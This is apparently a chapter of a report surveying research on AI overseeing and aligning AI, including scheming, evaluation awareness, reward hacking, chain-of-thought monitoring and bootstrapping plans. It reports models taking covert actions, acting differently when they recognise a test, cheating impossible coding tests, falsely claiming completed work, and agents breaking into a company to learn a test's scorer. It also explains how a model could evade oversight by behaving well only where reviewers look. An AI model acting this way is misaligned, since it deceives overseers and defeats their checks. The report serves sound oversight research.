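In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for confident errors in a supervisor's blind spots without adding a conflicting aim. A Llama model with three billion parameters supervised one with eight billion, using two collections of human judgments about harmful replies. Each model learned either by imitating preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which here meant learning by trial and error to earn a high score from a reward model. The four combinations on each collection gave eight settings.

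The blind-spot score is the share of a student's errors where the student gives the right reply less than 25% confidence and the supervisor gives it between 25% and 75%. Scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.457. The highest score came from the setting where both models were trained with reinforcement learning. The student got 2,339 of 5,000 test pairs wrong in that setting, and roughly 1,070 of those were confident errors on which the supervisor was uncertain.

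Settings with high scores tended to have students whose confidence varied a lot when the researchers repeated the weak labelling. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.929 (1 would mean identical rankings), and leaving out the worst setting reduced it only to 0.893. Calculating this variation doesn't require correct answers, so it might give a warning on questions where nobody has them. But it doesn't identify every bad case. On one of the two collections, the student with the most variable confidence did not have the highest blind-spot score, because how a supervisor was trained also affected where it was unsure. Osooli and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on the warning reduces the errors.

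This is weak evidence about capable students. In every setting, the student got about half of the test pairs wrong, which is no better than guessing. A model that guesses with confidence will make many confident errors, including some where its supervisor is unsure. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For the worst setting, it lists a standard deviation of 0.117 for the student's confidence across the test pairs, but its count of confident errors would require at least 0.17. Osooli and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove strategic intent.

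### Models that recognize a test

The most capable models can also behave differently depending on whether they think someone is checking. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compares an early and a late version of a model from one experimental OpenAI training run. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, so the increase was not a side effect of such training.

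Awareness of testing also changed what models did. The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when the researchers added thoughts about being tested to its reasoning, and more when they removed such thoughts.

This makes it harder to interpret the project's main result. The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

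A rough calculation suggests that o3's expressed awareness of being tested explains only a small part of its improvement. Even if every additional mention of being tested had prevented one covert action, that would account for 2.2 percentage points of the 12.6-point drop in such actions. But a model might recognize a test without mentioning it, and these figures can't show how often that happened.

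OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a smaller improvement in conversations representative of real use, where the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, we would expect a smaller improvement in realistic conversations if some of the larger improvement came from the model recognizing tests. OpenAI mentions this as a possible reason but doesn't claim to know whether it is the right one.

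Developers usually keep training until unwanted behaviour disappears. When that behaviour is scheming, the training may have removed the bad goal or taught the model to hide it better. OpenAI writes that the two outcomes "look the same from the outside".

To get closer to the dangerous case, the researchers gave a copy of o4-mini a hidden goal and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but on further probing they found cases where the model still broke the rules to pursue it. They had not tried to make the model resist the training. Apollo Research thinks such resistance might make the training less effective and wants others to study it.

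A related problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. An Anthropic study from November 2025 found that models that learn to trick their reward systems can go on to deceive and sabotage more widely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their production models increases reward-seeking, even as visible misbehaviour declines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July security test, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

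Reward-seeking, unlike scheming, doesn't require a secret long-term goal. But a model that does whatever it predicts will score well still has an incentive to learn what its overseer checks.

### Can overseers read the reasoning?

Much of this evidence comes from reading models' chain of thought, the text they write while working through a problem. In one test described by Apollo Research, o3 sometimes answered honestly only because it had correctly worked out that its alignment was being tested. An overseer who saw only the answers could have mistaken this for ordinary honesty.

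OpenAI considers this method reliable only if training puts no pressure on the written reasoning, which applies Cotra's rule to a particular tool. If developers penalized a model for writing down bad intentions, it might stop having them or just stop writing them down. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the field was not prepared for models that can tell when they are being tested or trained and whose reasoning people cannot read. It urged other developers to keep reasoning readable until they had better methods.

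The training against scheming somewhat resembles Shah's proposal, because it tries to get models to behave well for the right reasons. It teaches them to cite the rules in their reasoning and apply them. This probably helped them behave well on unfamiliar tasks, but it also makes a cited rule weaker evidence of why a model acted. Rarely, the trained models discussed the rules and took a covert action anyway, and in a few cases they badly misrepresented the rules or invented new ones.

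Reading a model's reasoning also has practical limits. The text can run to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion, and some models use words in unusual ways. A researcher may find several possible motives in it and have no way to tell which one led to the action.

### How many cases go unnoticed?

This section can only describe cases that researchers detected. These cases show that present models sometimes deceive, and that people who look carefully and have access to the models' reasoning can catch at least some of the deception. The cases alone can't show how much deception goes undetected.

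In 2025 there were reasons to think that the undetected part was not very dangerous. Apollo Research did not believe that models at the time were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming. The models often guessed wrong about what a test was for, and their covert actions were mostly reactions to the immediate situation, with no evidence of a long-term plan. OpenAI had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these judgments were about, and both organisations expected evaluation awareness to increase with capability.

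The evidence so far is mostly about the pressure that Hubinger thought a good overseer could handle. Training has produced models that exploit their scoring and sometimes hide things, and researchers have found many of these failures by examining the models' behaviour and reasoning. A model that understands its overseers well and plans around them would be a much harder test of oversight. The 2025 results include early signs of the abilities such a model would need, but no clear example of a model that does this.

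Overseers can sometimes estimate how many deceptions they miss by comparing two independent checks, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose one team reads the reasoning in a set of transcripts and finds 40 deceptions. Another team looks only at the actions and finds 30, including 24 that the first team also found. The second team caught 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all deceptions, there were 30/0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams found 46, so they missed about four.

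This estimate assumes that a deception one team misses is no more likely than any other to escape the second team. A model that could tell when people were likely to examine its work would break that assumption. It could behave well in every transcript that either team might read and deceive elsewhere, and the calculation would still give a small number of missed cases.

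## Can people check alignment research they could not have done themselves?

Leike's plan for AI-run alignment research only requires people to recognize good research when an AI produces it, even if they couldn't have done it themselves. In 2022 he called this AI a "minimal viable product" for alignment. It would only have to match the best human experts at alignment research and be aligned well enough for that one job. People would supervise it by evaluating its proposals, which Leike thought feasible because he believed evaluating research is easier than producing it. Christiano relied on the same premise when he replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* that year.

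Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof without knowing how the author found it. Leike's critics doubt that alignment research is enough like these cases, even if the AI doing it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

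### Is checking really easier?

Wentworth objected that training an AI to write proposals reviewers find promising also trains it to write proposals that fool them. In his view, evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields define precisely what they study. Alignment has no such definitions yet, and he sees supplying them as the job of agent foundations.

He supported this with a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, far more look like good alignment proposals than are good ones, because being good is a further, complicated condition. Another participant in the discussion gave an example in which 2²⁰⁰ documents would look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A promising document picked at random would then work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰.

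Christiano replied that the same count applies to human authors, who sometimes write correct proposals because they don't pick persuasive documents at random. Wentworth answered that a human author can observe her own thinking, so she can base her trust in a proposal on how she reached it as well as on what it says. Colleagues who know how she thinks get some of this benefit too. An AI's thinking might be so different from a human's that faking a human-readable line of thought would be easier for it than following one.

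Christiano placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields where everything rests on complicated judgments. He thought fooling the reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is quick. But if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for holes, he expected good work to become easier fairly soon. He also pointed out that if nobody can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, human researchers are in serious trouble too, because they couldn't convince anyone that their correct proposals were right.

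Another participant feared the opposite, that people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. Cryptographers may have put ten times as much effort into learning what makes an encryption scheme secure as into designing AES, a widely used scheme, and they still haven't proved AES secure. Checking an encryption scheme takes little effort today partly because of that earlier work, and alignment researchers have done much less comparable work.

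Leike agreed with some of this. His plan would work if reviewers never accepted a bad proposal, even if they rejected many good ones, because the AI could always write more. He doubted that people could do this alone and put more hope in people working with AI assistants that point out flaws. His plan therefore depends on scalable oversight working for research proposals.

Wentworth has also argued that the intuition about easy checking comes from a class of problems that computer scientists define as having easily checked solutions. For other problems, a solution is easier to produce than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Many important claims in alignment say that something is absent, for instance that a model has no hidden goal. Such a claim may remain unproven however many tests the model passes,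 though a single counterexample would refute it.

### The client and the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth predicts that people who hand alignment research to an AI will be unable to tell whether what they are asking for makes sense. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The client concludes that this must be possible in principle, even after the expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them.

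In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. Researchers examine the model's internals and find only a prediction of what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't lying and trusts the answer. But a prediction about text has no particular connection to whether the plan will work. The inspection tools worked perfectly, but the boss misunderstood what they showed. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler.

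A client needs expertise to recognize a better expert, so hiring one doesn't solve the problem. Trying again doesn't help either, because a client who doesn't notice a failure can't learn from it. Similarly, human raters who can't tell an expert's reasoning from a confident imitation will reward both when they train a model.

Wentworth thinks better interfaces could prevent some mistakes. In one aircraft he describes, the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone attached a rubber wheel to its lever. Those pilots found out about their mistake at once, but the designer of an interface for alignment research would have to know beforehand which mistakes its users were likely to make. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to study it first, especially the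 parts that apply to systems much smarter than people. Even incomplete knowledge makes a reviewer more likely to notice an error.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that no output powerful enough to end the danger from AI would be safe to use merely because people had inspected it. He argues that an AI that outperforms people in some field will consider possibilities they can't go through, and that its output will have consequences they can't foresee. But superior ability doesn't defeat every check, since even the best mathematician can't make a wrong multiplication come out right. Yudkowsky's claim requires that nobody has a check that complete for an output that powerful. This is plausible for a plan that would change the whole world, but much less so for individual research results, which are mostly what Leike's system would produce.

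### Which outsourced work comes with feedback?

Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that its argument would also rule out other outsourcing of mental work, which people do all the time. Tim Cook couldn't have designed the iPhone by himself, and no single person could design a modern airliner, yet phones and airliners work.

Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for reasons other than the work being easy to check. Often the buyer could have done the work, or is buying a standard product, such as a simple will. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors can tell when a colleague's treatment shouldn't work at all. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to track his customers, and the result was a mess.

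The uncle did notice that the app was bad, though. As another reader said, people don't need to know programming to see that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth replied that his uncle couldn't afford to keep paying developers until he found a competent one, and probably didn't realize how much better a good app would have been.

One reader suggested that a more useful test is whether a non-expert can verify the result. President Kennedy could not have designed a Moon rocket, but he could have seen whether the astronauts landed and came home. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because nobody at the time had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. The test gives different answers for different kinds of alignment research.

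| Outsourced work | How the buyer learns that it failed | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| An app for a small business | It is slow and crashes | The buyer hires someone else |
| A Moon landing | The astronauts don't land, or don't return | A terrible loss, but engineers can find the cause |
| A smallpox treatment in the 18th century | Nobody can tell reliably | Doctors go on using it |
| Code for an alignment experiment | It crashes, or others can't reproduce the results | Researchers correct it |
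| A judgment that a superhuman AI is safe | Perhaps only when the AI causes serious harm | There may be no second attempt |

The objection refutes any general rule that people can't outsource work they couldn't do themselves. It also suggests that much alignment research, such as writing code and running experiments, can be outsourced. But it doesn't help with the last row, and the reader who proposed the test agreed that people don't yet have a reliable way to verify a solution to alignment as a whole.

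### Rewarding the way an AI reasons

Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (February 2025) answers a version of this argument that he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". The worry is that if people train an AI on research they don't know how to do, it will repeat their bad ideas in a more polished form.

Clymer thinks graders can avoid this by judging how an agent reaches its conclusions. Graders who don't know the right answer can still reward an agent for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. He compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide a sliding stone but don't place it on the target.

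He suggests choosing questions on which graders have no strong opinions. For example, a question about how student-loan policy affects university enrolment would be better than one about whether guns should be legal, because graders might reward agents for agreeing with them about guns. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When they faced an important decision, such as whether to deploy a model, they would ask these agents to do research and debate that would take people many months.

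Clymer accepts that developers must test whether any of this works. They could, for example, leave everything written after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents forecast later events better than people did or rediscover the main results of alignment research from 2020 to 2025. Graders could then check the agents' work against known answers that they didn't have to work out themselves. Forecasts are straightforward to score, but alignment researchers disagree about which results from those years were valuable, so grading rediscoveries would require some of the judgment that the test is supposed to check.

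The method also works only if the agents start out mostly earnest and don't just want approval, as Clymer says himself.

One commenter thought Clymer had misunderstood what critics mean by "slop", which is work that is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work. This commenter had tried using language models for mathematics and unusual algorithms, and felt that finding the models' mistakes took longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that developers would train agents to look for such mistakes, so the agents should find them about as well as people do. Another commenter warned that agents could tell original research from questions that people know how to grade, unless developers restricted the agents' knowledge so severely that the agents became much less useful.

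Others in the discussion asked how much AI could speed up research without having good ideas of its own. One guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks might speed up safety work five to ten times. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up requires *p* = 0.9. But people have to check the AI's share. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 3.6. If checking takes as long as doing the work, there is no speed-up.

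### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they measure success with a number, such as a model's error in predicting text or the PGR of a weak-to-strong method. The second is ordinary empirical science, such as biology. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but they can test competing interpretations with further experiments. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without ever seeing the answer.

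Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work in alignment include descriptions of how AI could become dangerous and the original proposals for debate and iterated amplification. Einstein's theory of relativity does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because it made predictions that others could test. Conceptual work can become testable later, as scalable oversight did once models were capable enough for experiments.

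Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science, with help from experiments and mathematics, but a much weaker record with conceptual research, where disagreements persist. He is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. Doing a lot of it could then help with conceptual research. Automated researchers could test many versions of scalable oversight, improve the tools for reading a model's internals, and study how models behave on tasks that people can't grade.

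The last two would help people judge the process that produced a piece of research when they can't judge the research itself. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its contents, or find out who wrote it and how. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith says this evidence may be harder to get for AI, a point close to Wentworth's answer to Christiano.

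He is also unsure how much splitting up the evaluation would help. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. String theorists might fail in the same way with superhuman research. But the first automated researchers would only need to match top human experts, whose work should be much easier to evaluate.

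Even then, the plan requires some conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a human-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. But he says somebody still has to combine many sorts of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, which he considers a partly conceptual task.

A commenter on his essay objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. For example, published estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals include about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter believed that the shorter figure is actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so someone has to suspect that one of the experiments measures the wrong thing.

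Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that people can test the explanation once an AI suggests it. The commenter answered that an AI could still fail to suggest it. A reader can usually check whether an idea matters after an AI points out that a paper missed it, but can't verify an AI's claim that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith thought AI capabilities research had this problem to about the same degree, and the commenter roughly agreed. But a company that misses an idea for improving a model gets a somewhat worse model, while one that misses a reason why its safety tests are misleading may deploy a dangerous model that passed them all.

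### Errors without sabotage

Some oversight researchers share much of the critics' concern. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research never try to sabotage it. All four authors are at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one is Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate.

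They describe a programme in which people and copies of one AI agent study how to align the next, more capable agent. The programme produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, given all the evidence. The estimate must be both reassuring and well calibrated. If developers deploy 100 systems that they rate 99% likely to be safe, only about one should turn out unsafe. If the new agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to evaluate that research.

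Producing the assessment involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Not every fuzzy task is hard to supervise. People can't easily define what makes a picture show a bus, for example, but they are very good at recognizing one. It is far harder to decide what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one, or which research directions deserve more resources.

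Physicists also made serious errors of judgment. In the 19th century they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory made them abandon the idea. Such mistakes usually do little lasting harm in science because later work corrects them. But if developers make a mistake in a safety assessment, they may discover it only after deploying a misaligned system.

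Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that no reviewer would think to check.
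- Agents with the same parameters and training data tend to be wrong about the same things.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between results become hard to trace.
- Aligning a superintelligent system may require arguments that no human can follow.

At first, people would choose the goals and measures, and agents would do tasks that look well defined, although an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model already has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Later, agents might also invent the measures. If one invented a measure like PGR but with a hidden flaw, all later work that used it would inherit the flaw.

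Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. However, these figures come from tasks with a known right response, so they don't show how often errors in real research would escape reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research than in human research, but they don't measure whether this is true. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a trial of AI agents on alignment problems with measurable results. It cites their paper when warning that the trial's findings may not extend to open-ended research.

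### Evidence that fails together

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose developers run five safety tests, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the tests fail independently, the model has a 0.2⁵ chance of passing all five, or about 0.03%. If they always fail together, the chance is still 20%, and the last four tests add no information.

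Even a small weakness shared by all five tests can make an unsafe model much more likely to pass them all. Suppose the tests rely on an assumption that is false for 5% of unsafe models, and these models pass every test. Suppose also that the tests are otherwise independent and that each still passes 20% of unsafe models overall. An unsafe model then passes all five about 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often as if the tests were fully independent. Adding a hundred more tests with the same assumption could not bring the figure below 5%.

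Suppose half of the models that developers test are unsafe, safe models always pass, and each of five tests misses one in five unsafe models. If the tests miss unsafe models independently, about one in 3,000 of the models that pass all five is unsafe. If the tests always miss the same unsafe models, one in six is. Developers would see the same five passes in either case.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming but share one assumption about how to understand an agent's behaviour. Shared assumptions can come from the agents, from human reviewers with the same biases, or from methods that a whole field uses. Some are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others aren't.

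Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal that their errors are connected. Three results could each have a 50% chance of being wrong, with no correlation between any two, and still have a 25% chance of all being wrong, instead of the 12.5% that independence would give. This happens if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Errors can also become connected suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

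Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider. But if they let an agent choose the papers, they would have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

Leike accepts much of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that Claude was writing almost all of the research code for his work at Anthropic and doing most of the transcript reading. He also thinks that fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research is worth pursuing, might become the bottleneck. In the discussion that followed, Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, raised the problem of correlated errors with him. Pfau argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that relying on one model or a few similar ones would remove this protection. He added that all research involves small judgments throughout,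 so nobody could check every one.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the work while people still evaluate the important results, so they could notice such errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He also thought that most of the small judgments don't matter much, which is probably true of how an agent arranges its code or draws a chart. But people can only instruct a model to avoid errors they have noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about the errors people miss.

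### Possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that automated alignment research can work. They want agents that do hard-to-supervise tasks well at the first attempt, and they reject training on ordinary human ratings because approval on these tasks doesn't show that the work is correct. They also doubt that more training on checkable tasks will be enough. Models have become good at writing, a fuzzy task, but this may not show that skills carry over from checkable tasks, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and so can train models on it directly.

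One alternative is to train agents on a related task that people can grade. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, training on them may not help. To know whether the skill had carried over, developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how agents generalize or a way to grade the harder task, and they don't have either yet.

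The other alternative is scalable oversight, for instance splitting a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties. First, some of the smaller questions will still require judgment, although splitting helps as long as they are easier than the original. Second, somebody has to combine the answers. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. In a safety assessment, however, each answer is a probability, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on one another. Existing oversight methods have no good way to do this. Safety engineers record such dependencies in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which may help, but only with dependencies somebody has recognized.

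The paper proposes several experiments. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, or give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. They could also ask agents to predict events that depend on one another, which would directly test whether the agents can combine correlated evidence. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find the errors with AI help.

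A more unusual proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. Another agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer results to combine. But if the original papers all shared a mistake, a good condensed version would reproduce it, because the score measures agreement with the papers and not with the facts. Reviewers might still find the mistake more easily in a few studies than in the full body of research.

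### Who would do the checking?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main barriers to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building up institutions. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when AI is capable enough to do it. The paper questions the assumption behind this expectation, which is that a lack of intelligence holds the research back, so progress would speed up as AI became more capable and more dangerous.

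Reviewing is probably one such barrier. Suppose an organization has enough experts to review 20 papers a month properly, and its agents start producing 200. Either 180 papers go unreviewed or each one gets a tenth of the attention. More capable agents would write papers even faster, but they wouldn't give the organization more human experts, and six to twelve months is little time to train more. The organization could have AI agents review the papers, but it would then need some reason to trust those reviewers.

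## Can each generation of AI be trusted to align the next?

AI companies hope to get AIs they can trust as researchers and reviewers by *bootstrapping*. People align one AI of modest ability, it helps align a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. People would then have to vouch only for the first AI.

### The plan since 2023

The best-known plan for using AI to align its successors is OpenAI's Superalignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposes to build an alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

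Building the first such researcher would involve three kinds of work. Scalable oversight and research on generalization would provide a training signal for tasks that people can't evaluate. The team would then check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI noted that some assumptions might stop holding as models improved, including the assumption that models can't detect and undermine their supervision during training. It would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers.

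OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but its current plan is similar. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have reached the first target, based on its own measurements, and gives March 2028 as the date for the second. The 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

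OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, but the system it now expects in March 2028 is supposed to advance both deep learning and alignment, so it would make its successors more capable as well as safer. That date is eight months after the Superalignment team's July 2027 deadline for solving the core technical problems.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to take this process all the way safely, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capability.

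### A base case and an induction step

Bootstrapping has the same form as a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that something is true of the first number in a series and then that it passes from each number to the next. The two premises are:

- **Base case:** the first AI that takes over the work is aligned.
- **Induction step:** every aligned AI in the chain can produce a more capable successor that is also aligned.

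If the first AI is aligned and each AI passes on its goals correctly, every AI in the chain is aligned, however long the chain gets. Either condition can fail without the other. A trustworthy first AI might make a mistake when aligning its successor, and a perfect method for passing on goals would also pass on bad ones.

The word "aligned" can mean several things here. Greenblatt, who defends plans of this kind, wants the first AI to pursue its developers' aims reliably when they leave safety research to it, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. He doesn't require it to share all human values. The critics doubt that people can achieve even that reliability in an AI capable enough to be useful.

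### Too weak to help or too capable to trust

In *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish weak from strong superalignment. In the weak version, people use AI for limited jobs, mainly to help them understand the insides of neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares think some of this will probably work, and they welcome it. But people who can see that an AI is plotting to take over may still not know how to build one that isn't.

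In the strong version of using AI to align AI, the AI solves alignment itself. Critics argue that this would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust before alignment is solved. They argue that an AI of only human ability would fail as human researchers have, and that if it were honest, it would say it couldn't solve the problem.

This *threshold argument* compares the level of capability at which an AI could solve alignment with the level at which a misaligned AI could do irreparable harm. Bootstrapping would be fairly safe if the first were clearly lower, because even a misaligned helper could do the job without being able to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dangerous level comes first. One of Greenblatt's critics adds that even if there were such a gap, developers couldn't aim for it accurately with present tools and would probably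 go past it in pursuit of greater capability.

But an AI above both levels is a threat only if it is also misaligned. The same critic thinks it would be misaligned and would realize this. Human instructions contain conflicts and gaps that the AI has to resolve for itself. An AI that can do this well, and spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, will notice how its own motives differ from what its developers wanted. Greenblatt agreed that such an AI would understand its own motives, but asked why they had to be bad. The critic answered that the argument starts from that assumption, since people who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment for them.

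Greenblatt's answer to this is logically convincing. People would have to align only an AI just capable enough to take over the research, which may be much easier than aligning one far beyond human ability. Needing help to align the more capable AI doesn't show that they would fail to align the less capable one. The critic still thinks the two tasks are nearly the same because nobody can deliberately give a specific goal to any AI, weak or powerful.

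*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* similarly argues that solving alignment takes a large amount of difficult thinking, and that any system that could supply it quickly would already be superhuman. Making that system safe is therefore "alignment-complete", meaning that anyone who managed it would have essentially solved alignment already. One reader objected that a hard proof can start with easier lemmas. A program that only proves theorems could help with the mathematics of alignment while being far easier to align than a general superhuman AI. The reply was that such a program would help about as much as some extra mathematicians, and couldn't do the parts that depend on understanding what the research is for. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the theorem prover as weak superalignment. The remaining dispute is over how much of the problem people can divide into pieces like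 that.

### Which skill arrives first?

Some defenders of bootstrapping, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, expect AI to improve slowly enough that it can help with alignment for a period. In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen replies that slow progress isn't enough, because AI also has to become good at alignment research before it becomes dangerous or starts to speed up capabilities research. He expects the opposite order because capabilities research has clearer goals and results that are easier to check, and AI already helps to speed up matrix multiplication, design chips and generate training data. Human researchers have also made models more capable much faster than they have solved alignment problems.

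Lermen compares alignment to digging at a site where nobody knows what lies underground. If it is all sand, enough workers with shovels will eventually clear it, but he expects bedrock beneath the sand. He thinks AI labour would solve many smaller problems, particularly in interpretability, and then stall on questions about agency and decision theory that require a breakthrough.

OpenAI's figures partly fit this picture. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Agents had taken on more kinds of work since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report alignment research separately, so we can't tell from these figures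 which kind of research is speeding up more.

A reader told Lermen that the order of skills matters much less if a company has a lead over its competitors and seriously tries to make the plan work, because it could then hold back capabilities research while alignment caught up. Lermen expects most companies to use the time to race ahead. An example from OpenAI shows one practical difficulty with holding back capabilities research. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what this had freed. A restriction on one model would therefore do little to slow a company down unless it also covered how the company used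 the freed computing power.

### Could the first AI be trustworthy?

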